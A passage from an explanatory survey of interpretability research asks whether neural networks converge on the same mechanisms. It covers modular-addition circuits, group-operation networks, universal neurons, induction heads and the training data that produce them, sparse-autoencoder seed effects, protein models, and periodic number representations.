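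The pizza averages the two points instead, which gives (0.25, 0.07). This midpoint is at 15°, half the angle of the correct answer. For any pair of inputs, the midpoint lies either at half the angle of their sum or directly opposite that, so doubling its angle always gives the right position. A network can approximate the doubling with absolute values, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. Absolute values are easy for a network to compute, since |x| = [x]₊ + [−x]₊. The clock needs to multiply a coordinate of one input by a coordinate of the other, and Zhong and colleagues argue that a transformer uses its attention mechanism for this.

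In the pizza, unlike the clock, all the scores fall as the inputs get further apart on the circle, because the inputs' midpoint moves closer to the centre. For 10 and 3, the correct answer scores only 0.26. The pairs (1, 7) and (2, 8) both have their midpoint at the centre, so the pizza gives them the same scores, although their sums are 8 and 10. Networks compensate by using several circles with different frequencies, because two numbers opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. When Zhong and colleagues restricted one pizza network, trained with p = 59, to a single circle, its accuracy fell to 32.8%. With three circles, it was 91.4%.

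This weakness also helps identify which algorithm a network uses. The score of the correct answer should depend on the distance between the inputs in a pizza network but not in a clock network. Zhong and colleagues measured this on a scale from 0, where distance accounts for all the variation in the score, to 1, where it accounts for none. The value was 0.17 for a transformer whose attention they had fixed at a constant value and 0.85 for an ordinary transformer. In the constant-attention transformer, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the scores from a single circle, and the clock formula explained about 75%.

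Which of the two algorithms a network learned depended heavily on its design. Zhong and colleagues blended constant and learned attention in varying proportions and found a fairly sharp boundary. Networks used the pizza algorithm when attention was mostly constant and the clock algorithm when it was mostly learned. In wider networks, the boundary lay closer to fully learned attention. Zhong and colleagues report that small changes in initialization can also lead to a different algorithm, but the clearest pattern in their results is the effect of design, which is weak evidence about the role of chance.

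Many of the networks Zhong and colleagues trained used neither algorithm. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers, and between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers, passed their test for a circular arrangement. Some of the others arranged the numbers along lines or three-dimensional curves, which the team did not analyse in detail. The test was strict, since it required the four main directions of variation to be almost pure waves. Even so, the circle looks less universal here than *Beyond Neural Collapse* suggests.

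### One algorithm or two

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) later disputed that the clock and the pizza are really different. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, they treat the two as implementations of one more abstract algorithm, based on the Chinese remainder theorem. Under this theorem, a number can be recovered from its remainders when divided by several smaller numbers that share no factors. For example, the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13 is 10.

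In this account, each frequency in the network acts roughly like one divisor. A neuron with a given frequency is active only for a group of answers that lie close together on its circle. One frequency leaves many candidates, but the correct answer is the candidate common to all of them. The network needs only a few frequencies, and the theory predicts that their number grows with the logarithm of p. McCracken and colleagues confirmed this in trained networks over a wide range of p.

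Almost any two solutions look the same if described abstractly enough, so it matters that the theory's prediction about the number of frequencies could have proved wrong. The prediction also suggests how much depends on the random seed. With p = 59 there are 29 distinct frequencies and 3,654 possible sets of three, so two networks can run the same algorithm with no frequency in common. The exception is a network with one hidden layer and no learned embedding of its inputs, which uses every available frequency, so the seed doesn't affect which ones it uses.

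*On the geometry and topology of representations* goes further and argues that trained networks don't use the clock at all. Its starting point is that a typical first-layer neuron adds a wave in a to a wave in b:

cos(θ_a + φ₁) + cos(θ_b + φ₂)

Here θ_a and θ_b are the inputs' positions on the circle, and φ₁ and φ₂ are shifts that the neuron learns. If the shifts are equal in every neuron, the layer contains only the sum of the two points, so its activations fill a disc, as in the pizza. If the shifts are unrelated, the layer represents the two points separately and its activations form a torus, the surface of a ring. Such neurons can't produce the clock's single circle in either case.

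The researchers then examined the clock and pizza networks published by Zhong and colleagues. In both, two dimensions accounted for more than 99% of the variation among first-layer neurons with the same frequency, and the activations formed the same disc. The two designs also remained almost indistinguishable across hundreds of newly trained networks. Another design, which passes on the two inputs separately, formed a torus instead, and this torus can be flattened into the disc.

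These results concern the inputs to the first layer of neurons after attention, while the distance measure of Zhong and colleagues concerns the output scores, so both findings can be right. The two kinds of network may share their early geometry but differ in how strongly their scores depend on distance. But the 2023 result no longer shows that networks trained on the same data learn unrelated circuits.

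Recurrent networks, which read a sequence step by step and keep an internal state as they go, show a similar contrast between levels. In 2019 Niru Maheswaranathan and colleagues compared large numbers of them on tasks from neuroscience. The geometry of the internal states varied between networks, especially between different designs, but the structure of their fixed points, the states a network stays in until new input arrives, tended to recur. For example, a network that has to remember whether the last signal was positive or negative needs a stable state for each. The task determines how many such states there must be and how the network moves between them, but not where they lie in activation space.

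### A family of solutions

Modular addition is an example of a group, a set of operations in which doing one operation after another always has the same result as a single operation in the set. Another is S₅, the 120 ways of rearranging five objects. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) trained networks to take two operations from a group and name the single operation they combine to.

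They found that one algorithm could describe their networks across seven groups and two network designs. The network represents each element a as a matrix ρ(a), chosen so that multiplying matrices has the same effect as combining elements: ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab). It then gives each candidate answer c the score

tr(ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹))

where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries and c⁻¹ is the operation that undoes c. The score is highest when c = ab, because the product is then the identity matrix. In modular addition the matrices are rotations, and the algorithm reduces to the clock.

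Every finite group has a limited list of basic matrix systems, called irreducible representations, from which all the others can be built. S₅ has six besides the trivial one. A network can use one or several of them, and Chughtai and colleagues checked which ones networks learned when trained on S₅ from 50 different seeds. Most networks used two, typically the one-dimensional "sign" representation and the four-dimensional "standard" one. Others used different representations or more of them, and none used the six-dimensional one. The order in which the representations appeared during training also varied.

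All the networks used the same algorithm and drew on the same list of possible features, but the features a particular network used depended partly on its random seed. Chughtai and colleagues take this as evidence for weak universality and against strong universality. They compare the list of features to a periodic table. A researcher who knew the list could recognize the features a new network had learned, but would still need to inspect the network to find out which ones it used.

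Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) soon challenged this account of the algorithm in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*. They repeated the setup for S₅ and S₆ and reached a different explanation. In their account, most neurons track simple facts about the combined rearrangement, such as whether it moves the first object to the fifth place. The inputs from the first and second rearrangements cancel exactly when the fact is true, so the neuron fires only when it is false. There are 25 such facts for S₅, and together they identify every rearrangement, so the network does not need to multiply matrices.

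Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found that both groups had described real properties of the neurons but neither had fully explained how the neurons work together. In their explanation, the matrices of a representation permute a small set of vectors, and the network has at least one neuron for each ordered pair of vectors in the set. They tested the explanation by using it to prove a minimum accuracy for each of 100 networks trained on S₅, in less time than checking every input would take. The proof guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 networks. It gave no guarantee for about half, and many of these deviated from the explanation. The same method gave no guarantee for any network when it used the explanation of Stander and colleagues.

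The new account also explains why some solutions are more common than others. S₅ has two four-dimensional representations, and it had puzzled Chughtai and colleagues that networks learned one much more often. The smallest set of vectors has five members for the common representation and ten for the rare one, so a complete circuit needs 5² = 25 and 10² = 100 neurons respectively. The fewer vectors a representation's smallest set has, the more often networks learned that representation. The seed determines which solution a network learns, but those that need fewer neurons come up more often, much as evolution tends to reuse a small subset of the genes that could affect a trait.

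Two teams examined the same kind of network and described different mechanisms, so part of the disagreement between these studies came from the researchers rather than the networks. Stander and colleagues had supported their explanation by changing activations and observing the effect. Wu and colleagues made the same changes in a network where that explanation could not be true, and the results still seemed to support it. An intervention can therefore seem to confirm a mechanism that the network does not use. A study that compares mechanisms across corpora could likewise report a difference when only the researchers' descriptions differ.

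### Neurons and attention heads in language models

Nobody can list every possible solution for a language model, so researchers have gone back to matching parts of one network with parts of another. In *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025) compared five separately trained copies of GPT-2 Small, an early language model from OpenAI. They ran 5 million tokens (words or pieces of words) through each copy. For a given neuron, they then looked for the neuron in another copy whose activations correlated best with its own.

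With thousands of candidates, the best match will have a fairly high correlation even if the neurons have nothing special in common. To correct for this, the researchers used a method from earlier work by Wes Gurnee and colleagues. They mixed the second model's neurons at random, found the best match among these mixtures, and subtracted its correlation from that of the real best match. They called a neuron universal with respect to the second model if the difference was above 0.5.

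By this definition, 4.74% of neurons were universal after 100,000 training steps and 5.71% after 300,000. The figure depends heavily on the cutoff. At 300,000 steps, it was 11.33% with a cutoff of 0.4 and 2.41% with a cutoff of 0.6. More than 80% of universal neurons were still universal at the next checkpoint, and in the last two layers more than 90% were.

Nandan and colleagues then set the outputs of the universal neurons to zero. The model's predictions changed substantially, most of all when the neurons were in the first layer. Doing the same to the non-universal neurons had little effect, which is surprising because they outnumber the universal ones by about 16 to 1. The result needs to be replicated before anyone concludes that a small shared core determines most of a model's predictions. The low percentages of universal neurons don't show that the models are mostly different either,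 because a feature can recur in a group of neurons without recurring in any single one, as it did in the image classifiers.

Attention heads give a different picture of what recurs. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, proposes five ways in which a part of one model can correspond to a part of another:

- Functional: the two parts do the same job.
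- Developmental: they form at a similar point in training.
- Positional: they sit in the same layer, or at a similar relative depth.
- Relational: they interact with other parts of their models in the same way.
- Configurational: they occupy a similar region of weight space or activation space.

Trott thinks the functional kind is probably the only one strictly necessary for calling two mechanisms the same. The others show how far a finding generalizes. For example, if a head forms at the same time in every model but in different layers, a researcher knows when to look for it but not where.

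Trott tested two of the five on heads that attend to the previous token. He used Pythia, a family of open language models trained on the same data, in four sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with nine random seeds for each size. At 16 points in each model's training, Trott recorded the largest share of attention that any head gave to the previous token.

The heads appeared at similar times in all the models, after roughly 1,000 training steps or 2 billion tokens. Their growth curves had an average correlation of 0.99 between seeds of the same model size and 0.95 between models of different sizes. Any two curves that start low, rise and level off will correlate strongly, so the similar time of onset is better evidence. In larger models the heads formed slightly earlier and became more specialized. The layer in which they formed was less consistent. In the smallest model, it tended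 to be the third with some seeds and the fourth with others. Trott measured only where the heads attended, not whether the models used them for their predictions, so functional correspondence remains untested here.

### When the tool depends on the seed

All these comparisons rely on some method of finding the parts to compare, and the method can add differences of its own. The problem is most serious for sparse autoencoders, because they are also trained from random seeds. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, cite work by Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose, who found that sparse autoencoders trained on the same data with different seeds learn substantially different features.

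Ghosh and colleagues studied how the amount of training data affects the features that sparse autoencoders learn. They trained autoencoders on activations from one layer of Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, and compared each with a reference autoencoder trained on 500 million tokens. A sparse autoencoder has two directions for each feature, one for detecting it and one for adding it back when reconstructing the activation. The researchers matched each feature to the reference twice, once by each direction. If both matches gave the same reference feature, they counted that reference feature as the counterpart. They counted a feature as shared if it had a counterpart and both its directions had a cosine similarity above 0.7 with the counterpart's.

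| Type of sparse autoencoder | Training tokens | Features with a counterpart | Shared features |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 5 million | 76% | 28% |
| ReLU | 25 million | 83% | 41% |
| ReLU | 50 million | 85% | 47% |
| BatchTopK | 5 million | 67% | 2% |
| BatchTopK | 25 million | 80% | 17% |
| BatchTopK | 50 million | 83% | 29% |

The two types differ in how they limit the number of active features. In both, more than half of the features failed the strict test even with 50 million tokens, although by then the autoencoders reconstructed the model's activations almost as well as the reference did. A counterpart that fails the strict test may be a different feature altogether. In one such pair, one feature responded to words about diseases and medical research, and its counterpart to mathematical expressions and code.

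These figures don't isolate the effect of the seed, because Ghosh and colleagues also varied the amount of data. But every autoencoder in the table was trained on activations from the same layer of the same language model, so differences between language models can't explain any of the mismatch. If a researcher trained one such autoencoder on each of two models and found that 29% of the features matched, the models could still be identical.

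Another 2026 study, by Gleb Gerasimov and colleagues, suggests a source for some of the mismatch. According to Ghosh and colleagues' summary, the features that change with the seed contribute little to the reconstruction and lie in small subspaces that recur across seeds. If so, the autoencoders are dividing the same subspace along different directions, as the neurons of the image classifiers did in 2015. Researchers can address this by comparing subspaces instead of single features. They can also train several sparse autoencoders on each language model and measure how often their features match. There is evidence that two models differ only if their features match less often than features from autoencoders trained on the same model.

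## Attention heads that copy repeated patterns and the data that produce them

To compare models trained on different data, researchers need a mechanism they can recognize in all of them. The best-known candidate is the induction head, an attention head that continues a pattern from earlier in the text. Sawant and Krejčí present it as a central example of what circuit analysis can find.

### How an induction head works

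At each token, an attention head spreads a total weight of 1 over that token and the ones before it, then copies information from them in proportion to the weights. Researchers say that the head attends to the tokens with high weights. An induction head relies on another head in an earlier layer. Consider how the pair would continue the sequence "red fox met red":

1. The earlier head attends from each token to the one before it and copies that token's identity forward. Position 2 now holds "fox, preceded by red", position 3 holds "met, preceded by fox", and position 4 holds "red, preceded by met".
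2. At position 4, the induction head compares the current token, "red", with the "preceded by" labels. The label at position 2 matches, so the head attends there.
3. The head copies the token at position 2, which raises the model's score for "fox" as the next word.

The earlier head is of the type that Trott timed across seeds in the Pythia models. Because the circuit compares tokens instead of recalling particular pairs, it also works on sequences that never appeared in training. Researchers use this to detect it. They feed the model N random tokens followed by the same N tokens again, and average the attention that a head gives to the correct place. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) writes the score as:

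score = (1/(N − 1)) × Σ a(i, i − N + 1), summed from i = N + 1 to i = 2N − 1

Here a(i, j) is the attention from position i to position j. For the sequence A B C D E A B C D E, N is 5. At the second A, in position 6, the score counts attention to position 2, the B that followed the first A.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defined an induction head as one that shows this attention pattern and whose output also raises the logit of the token it attends to. Many later studies measure only the attention pattern. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) is one of them, but it warns that a high score on this measure is only a proxy and that confirming a true induction head requires analyzing the mechanism.

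### Where researchers have found them

Olsson and colleagues examined 34 transformers with up to 40 layers and 13 billion parameters. Induction heads formed abruptly, early in training, in the models with more than one layer. In the same short period, these models became much better at in-context learning, which means using earlier parts of the input to predict later ones. When the researchers removed the induction heads from small attention-only models, almost all of this ability disappeared. They did not run such tests on the large models, and they called their evidence preliminary.

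*Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports top scores between 0.87 and 0.98 in eight small open models, compared with about 0.01 for a random head. Removing the top head from the smallest model reduced the model's copying score by 1.41, while removing the feed-forward block in the same layer, which processes each token separately, reduced it by 2.16. The head is therefore only part of the copying mechanism.

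In an early comparison of corpora, Olsson and colleagues trained one set of small models on web text, books and about 10% Python code, and another set on books alone. Both sets went through the same transition. This is weak evidence of convergence, because both corpora contained books, and each model was trained only once, so the study could not measure how much the results vary by chance.

### What the training data must contain

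Chan, Santoro and colleagues varied the data much more in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2022). Their transformers saw eight handwritten characters with labels, then a ninth character to classify. Each character kept its label throughout training, so a model could store the labels in its weights (in-weights learning) or read them from the examples (in-context learning). In "bursty" sequences, the character to classify and one other character each appeared three times among the eight examples, so choosing the most common label would not work. To test in-context learning, the researchers randomly assigned the labels 0 and 1 to two new characters.

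In-context learning improved as the share of bursty sequences rose and as the number of characters rose from 100 to 12,800, which made each character rarer. The models needed both properties to learn in context. In-weights learning usually got worse as in-context learning got better. Chan and colleagues also varied the skew of the character frequencies by making the frequency of the x-th most common character proportional to 1/x^α. With α = 0, models learned only in context, and with a strong skew they relied on their weights. With α = 1, which is close to the skew of word frequencies in natural languages, they learned in both ways. The study measured accuracy, so it doesn't show which circuits the models formed.

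Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, measured the heads directly. They first trained a two-layer transformer on English web text. Shortening the context to 16 tokens or fewer prevented induction heads from forming. A short context contains fewer repeats, but it also changes how much text the model sees at each training step. The researchers therefore kept the context and batch sizes fixed and varied the share of text pieces that contained a repeated pair of tokens. The heads became weaker as this share fell, and none formed when it was only 30%.

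They then generated artificial text from the statistics of English word pairs while controlling two quantities. Frequency is the share of tokens that repeat an earlier token in the context. Reliability is the probability that the token that followed it last time follows it again. Across 60 models, one for each combination, they found a fairly clear boundary:

reliability = 0.156 × frequency^(−0.378)

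On this curve the fitted model predicts a score of 0.5, and somewhat weaker heads form just below it. The curve gives these values:

| Frequency | Reliability on the boundary |
|---|---|
| 1% | 89% |
| 10% | 37% |
| 50% | 20% |
| 90% | 16% |

Reliability matters more than frequency. Induction heads formed when frequency was 10% and reliability was 90%, but not when the values were swapped, although 9% of the tokens completed a repeated pair in both cases. This makes sense because at 10% reliability, a head that copied the previous continuation would be wrong nine times out of ten.

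Repetition was not enough either. In a third experiment, Aoyama and colleagues generated sequences from nine artificial sources. When each token was independent of the one before it, no head reached a high attention score, even with frequency and reliability both at 90%, though other measures showed partial copying. Near the boundary, at a frequency of 10% and a reliability of 30%, heads formed only for the source that had both a skewed distribution like that of natural language and groups of tokens with similar uses.

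Chance seems to have little effect on when the heads form. Aoyama and colleagues trained six combinations of batch and context size on natural text with three seeds each, and the time of formation varied little between seeds. Model size had no significant effect on it either. Batch size and context size predicted it well:

tokens seen before formation ≈ e^13.26 × (batch size)^0.63 × (context size)^0.38

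With a context of 1,024 tokens, the circuit would form after about 46 million tokens at a batch size of 16 and about 410 million at a batch size of 512. Two models can therefore form the same circuit after very different amounts of training data because of settings unrelated to the data's content.

### Few tasks or many

In the character experiments, the data determined whether models used the context at all. The data can also determine which rule a model applies to its context. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, trained transformers to predict y from x when y = w·x plus noise, where x and w are lists of eight numbers. Each sequence used a single w, which the model had to work out from up to 16 examples. The researchers varied M, the number of different w's in the training data.

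A model could solve this task in two ways. The memorized solution stores the M training values and averages them, giving most weight to those that best fit the examples:

weight of wᵢ ∝ exp(−(sum of squared errors of wᵢ) / 2σ²)

where σ² is the variance of the noise. The general solution is ridge regression, a standard formula that estimates any w:

w = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹Xᵀy

Here X contains the example inputs, y the example outputs, and I is the identity matrix. The memorized and general solutions differ on new tasks. Suppose x is a single number and every training line had a slope of 1 or 3. Given enough points from a line with slope 5, the memorized solution would settle on a slope of 3, while the general solution would get close to 5.

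With few training tasks, the transformers' predictions matched the memorized solution. They switched to the general solution between 2^14 and 2^15 tasks, or roughly 16,000 to 33,000. Training on more sequences from the same tasks moved the model towards the memorized solution below that threshold and towards the general one above it. A smaller transformer switched at about 2^11.5 tasks, or 2,900.

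The memorized solution has the lowest possible training error for any finite M, so the training objective alone can't explain why models abandon it. The model's limits also matter, since the threshold fell when the researchers penalized large weights more heavily and rose when they added layers or widened them. A larger model may therefore need more varied data before it learns the general rule. These results come from one artificial prediction task and give no reason to expect the same threshold in a language model.

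### When the ability fades

A model that has learned to use its context can later stop doing so. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on data that either in-context or in-weights learning could fit. In-context learning often appeared first, and in-weights learning then replaced it while the training error kept falling.

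Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, looked for the cause in a two-layer transformer trained on handwritten characters. The model ended up with a hybrid strategy. It remembered which label belonged to a character, but could give that label only if it appeared in the context. The second-layer heads that had served as induction heads still copied labels to the output, but first-layer heads that had attended to the previous token now attended to their own.

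The researchers confirmed this by swapping layers between versions of the model saved at different stages of training. Once the circuit had first formed, replacing an earlier version's second layer with the one from the end of training barely changed its behaviour. Freezing the first layer kept the model from switching strategies. Comparing only the second layers would therefore have revealed the same components before and after the algorithm changed.

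Whether in-context learning faded also depended on the data. It persisted when the matching character in the context was the same image as the one to classify, rather than another person's drawing of that character. In the language models that Olsson and colleagues studied, in-context learning also stayed roughly constant for the rest of training.

### Proteins and DNA

If repetition in the training data causes induction heads to form, they should also form in models trained without any human language. Proteins are a good test because many contain repeated segments, often with mutations accumulated since the segment was copied. A protein language model learns to fill in hidden amino acids in a chain made from 20 standard kinds.

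Kantroo, Wagner and Machta (2025) showed in *In-Context Learning can distort the relationship between sequence likelihoods and biological fitness* that such models look up repeats. They gave a transformer called ESM2 a protein segment followed by a second copy of it, and hid one amino acid in the first copy. The second copy made the model almost certain of the hidden amino acid. Hiding the matching amino acid in the second copy as well brought the uncertainty back, but hiding a different one did not. When they replaced the matching amino acid with another, the model usually predicted the replacement, even where it fitted the protein badly. These experiments changed only the input, so they show what the model copies but not which components do the copying.

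In *Induction Meets Biology*, Pomerants, Nikankin and colleagues (2026) traced the components that process repeats in two other protein transformers, ESM-3 and ESM-C. They ran each model on a protein with a repeat and on an altered version in which similar amino acids replaced those in one copy of the repeat. They kept the original activations in a chosen set of components and patched in activations from the altered version everywhere else. In ESM-3, keeping the original activations in about 17% of the attention heads and feed-forward blocks was enough to preserve 85% of the performance on imperfect repeats.

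Of the 149 attention heads in the set, 99 attended to positions at a fixed distance, 43 favoured particular amino acids, and the remaining seven behaved like induction heads. The fixed-distance heads gather information about a position's neighbours, as the earlier head does in a language model. The induction heads then attend to the matching position in the other copy of the repeated pattern and raise the score of the amino acid there. They copy the matching token instead of the one after it because these models receive the sequence on both sides of the gap.

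The patching experiment tested all of the circuit's components together. The evidence for each component's role is weaker, because it comes from attention patterns and approximate measures of influence. The protein circuit also contains parts that the account of language models does not include, such as neurons that respond to groups of chemically similar amino acids. Of the two protein models, ESM-3 and ESM-C, only ESM-3, which also learned from protein structures, uses neurons related to how the chain folds.

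For DNA, the evidence is only behavioural. In *Genomic Next-Token Predictors are In-Context Learners*, Breslow, Mishra and colleagues (2025) gave a DNA model, Evo2, and a language model, Qwen3, the same puzzles about eight-bit strings, written in each model's own alphabet. Both models improved steadily with more examples, but this does not show whether Evo2 has induction heads. Code is also a gap in this comparison, because the Python in Olsson and colleagues' corpus was mixed with much more English.

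In English text, artificial token sequences and proteins, what followed a pattern before is likely to follow it again, but the three have little else in common. The core of the circuit forms in models trained on each of them, which is evidence that the models converge on an algorithm. When Aoyama and colleagues removed that regularity from the data, the circuit did not form, so its absence is an adaptation to the data rather than a sign of contingency. None of these studies trained models with several random seeds on each of several corpora, so they can't show whether the corpus affects details of the circuit, such as its layer or strength, more than the seed does.

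### How much the transformer's design explains

All the models in which researchers found these heads were transformers, whose design may make this solution unusually easy to reach. *How Transformers Get Rich* (2024) proves that two attention layers with one head each are enough to implement an induction head. Olsson and colleagues also showed that the design affects when the circuit forms. They modified the attention mechanism so that each token could be matched partly by the token before it, which is the earlier head's usual function. With this change, in-context learning developed even in one-layer models and developed sooner in two-layer models.

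Even among transformers, a model's design can change the algorithm. Olsson and colleagues saw signs of a different algorithm in GPT-2, which adds position information to each token's representation. In "red fox met red", an earlier head finds the first "red" and copies its position, 1. The induction head adds one and attends to position 2, "fox". This gives the same output without needing a head to label "fox" with the token before it.

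Other designs often fail on data that produce in-context learning in transformers. Chan and colleagues trained recurrent networks on the same character sequences as their transformers, with the same number of layers and parameters, and none did better than chance. Kantroo and colleagues found that a protein model built from convolutions, which combine nearby positions, predicted repeats with certainty only when they were shorter than about 70 amino acids. The predictions of a protein model based on Mamba, a design that carries a running summary of the sequence instead of using attention, never reached full certainty.

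*Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models* (Arora, Rathi and colleagues, 2025) compared the mechanisms that different model designs use. Small models read pairs of keys and values, such as "K 4 P 7 S 2", and had to give the value for one key. The researchers replaced that key in the input, which made the answer wrong, and then restored the original activations at one position between the two layers.

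| Model (largest size tested) | Original input | Key replaced | Activations restored at the value | Activations restored at the final query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 100% | 5% | 100% | 4% |
| Mamba | 90% | 5% | 5% | 90% |

The percentages are the average probability of the correct answer. In the transformer, information about the key had moved to the value by the end of the first layer, as it does in an induction circuit. In Mamba, the first layer had already moved the answer to the final query. Further tests showed that Mamba still links keys to values, but within a single layer, using a short convolution that mixes each token with the few before it. *Towards Universality* (2024) likewise found that Mamba's mechanism resembles the transformer's, with slight differences in how the parts implement it.

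When Arora and colleagues removed the short convolutions, Mamba could no longer learn the task. Without them, it still learned a second task, in which a key and its value need not be adjacent, using a two-layer mechanism like the transformer's. Mamba has no attention heads, so the algorithm is not specific to attention. But a network's design determines whether it learns the algorithm and which parts carry it out.

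## Number representations in models trained on altered text

Induction heads form in models trained on English and in models trained on proteins, but those two kinds of data differ in many ways. A more controlled test alters a single property of one corpus and trains the same model again. *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports such tests of how language models represent numbers. Earlier researchers had found the same repeating pattern in the number representations of many models and generally took it as evidence that predicting text teaches models something structured about numbers.

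### Peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10

Before its first layer, a language model converts each token into a list of values called an embedding. Llama 3, a family of open models from Meta, has a separate token for every whole number from 0 to 999, so researchers can put these 1,000 embeddings in order and look for patterns. If one coordinate of the embedding rises and falls once every ten numbers, then 7, 17 and 27 have similar values on it, and the embeddings have a periodic feature with a period of 10.

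The Fourier transform finds such features by comparing the embeddings with waves of different frequencies:

F(ν) = (1/√N) × Σ e(n) × exp(−2πiνn), summed from n = 0 to n = N − 1

Here N is the number of embeddings, ν is the frequency in cycles per step, and the exponential combines a cosine wave and a sine wave. The power at frequency ν is the squared length of F(ν). A peak in the power at ν = 1/10 indicates a feature with a period of 10.

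Fu and colleagues found peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in every system they examined, including five families of transformers, four language models of other designs, and GloVe and FastText, two older methods that give each word a fixed embedding. The same three peaks appeared without a model when they represented each number only by how often it occurs in the training text.

Number frequencies in text are periodic because people prefer round numbers. Woodin, Winter and colleagues (2023), in *Large-scale patterns of number use in spoken and written English*, counted numbers in a collection of 100 million words of British English. The number 100 appeared 14,819 times, 99 appeared 881 times and 101 appeared 429 times. Jansen and Pollmann (2001), in *On Round Numbers*, reported that roundness also affects number frequency in Dutch, German and French.

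A preference for multiples of ten is enough to produce all three peaks. A pattern that repeats every ten steps can contain waves that complete one, two, three, four or five cycles in those ten steps. Waves with one, two and five cycles have periods of 10, 5 and 2.

### Why a peak is not enough

Fu and colleagues also trained a linear probe to predict n mod T, the remainder after dividing n by T, from the embedding e(n). With T = 10 the remainder is the last digit, and with T = 2 it shows whether n is odd or even. They tested the probe only on numbers it had not seen in training. This matters because the embeddings in their own models have 1,024 dimensions, more than the count of numbers studied, so a probe could fit almost any labelling of its training examples.

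They scored the probe with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for guessing:

κ = (accuracy − 1/T) / (1 − 1/T)

They report κ as a percentage, so 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. For example, a κ of 85.4 at T = 10 corresponds to an accuracy of 86.9%. They call it spectral convergence when the same peaks appear in different systems, and geometric convergence when classes appear that a linear probe can separate.

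Four numbers are enough to show how the two can come apart. Take 0, 1, 2 and 3 with T = 2, and write each as n = r + 2m, where r is 0 for even numbers and 1 for odd ones. Give each number an embedding with a single coordinate:

e(n) = A·r + B·m

At period 2, the wave in the Fourier transform alternates between 1 and −1, so

F(1/2) = ½ × [e(0) − e(1) + e(2) − e(3)] = ½ × [0 − A + B − (A + B)] = −A

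The power is A², whatever the value of B. But B determines whether a probe can tell odd from even. With A = 1:

| n | r | m | e(n) when B = 0.1 | e(n) when B = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 10 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1.1 | 11 |

When B is 0.1, a threshold at 0.5 separates the two even numbers from the two odd numbers. When B is 10, the order along the line is even, odd, even, odd, and no threshold classifies more than three of the four correctly. In general, accuracy for this construction is at most 1/T + (T − 1)/N. With 1,000 numbers and T = 10, that is 10.9%, barely above the 10% expected from guessing, regardless of the peak's height.

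The power depends only on the distance between class averages, while a probe's success also depends on how close the members of each class are to their average. In the example, the variance between classes is A²/4 and the variance within them is B²/4, so the ratio is 100 when B is 0.1 and 0.01 when B is 10. Real embeddings have many dimensions, so variation in directions unrelated to the remainder need not affect a probe. The probe fails when the variation within classes is large in the same directions as the periodic signal.

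A peak is still necessary for the probes in this study. If the power is zero at the frequencies 1/T, 2/T and so on up to (T − 1)/T, every class has the same average embedding. Logistic regression, the method behind the linear probes, then does best by ignoring the embedding. Fu and colleagues state the result for all linear probes, which is slightly too strong. When the averages are equal, no linear probe can separate the classes perfectly, but some can still do better than chance. For example, suppose three even numbers have embeddings −1, −1 and 2, and three odd numbers have embeddings 1, 1 and −2. Both averages are zero, yet a threshold at zero classifies four of the six correctly.

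### Altering the text

For the data experiments, Fu and colleagues trained transformers with about 300 million weights on 10 billion tokens of educational web pages. They kept the design and the training method the same and altered the data in four ways:

- They blocked attention between parts of a text so that no part contained more than one, two or eight numbers.
- They cut the text into windows of 2, 4, 8 or 64 tokens.
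- They replaced the numbers in each text with a run of numbers from other texts, which kept realistic sequences of numbers but separated them from the words around them.
- They replaced every number with a random one, drawn according to how common each number is in the corpus.

The peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 survived every alteration almost unchanged. The probe scores did not:

| Training condition | κ at T = 10 |
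|---|---|
| Original text | 85.4 |
| At most eight numbers per part | 77.2 |
| Windows of 64 tokens | 72.0 |
| At most two numbers per part | 53.0 |
| Windows of 8 tokens | 51.7 |
| Windows of 4 tokens | 47.4 |
| At most one number per part | 45.0 |
| Windows of 2 tokens | 40.6 |
| Numbers swapped between texts | 28.8 |
| Numbers resampled by frequency | Chance |

Several kinds of evidence in the text therefore help make the classes separable. The words next to a number contribute. For instance, "st" can follow 21 and 31 but not 22 or 32, which may help explain why a window of only two tokens gives a score as high as 40.6. Other numbers nearby also contribute, since swapped numbers still score well above chance even though the surrounding words no longer fit them. The conditions that limit how many numbers appear together also shorten the visible text, so they don't completely isolate the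 effect of other numbers.

All the alterations left the overall frequency of each number roughly the same, which explains why the peaks survived. The experiments therefore show that uneven frequencies are sufficient for peaks in text-trained models, but they don't show what would happen if every number were equally common.

The probe results clearly show adaptation to the data, because removing the relevant statistics removed the classes. It is harder to tell how much of the smaller differences is due to chance, because Fu and colleagues averaged each score over 30 fits of the probe but report no comparison of language models trained on the same text from different seeds. A gap of a few points, such as the one between 45.0 and 40.6, could be chance, but the fall from 85.4 to 28.8 and then to nothing is much less likely to be.

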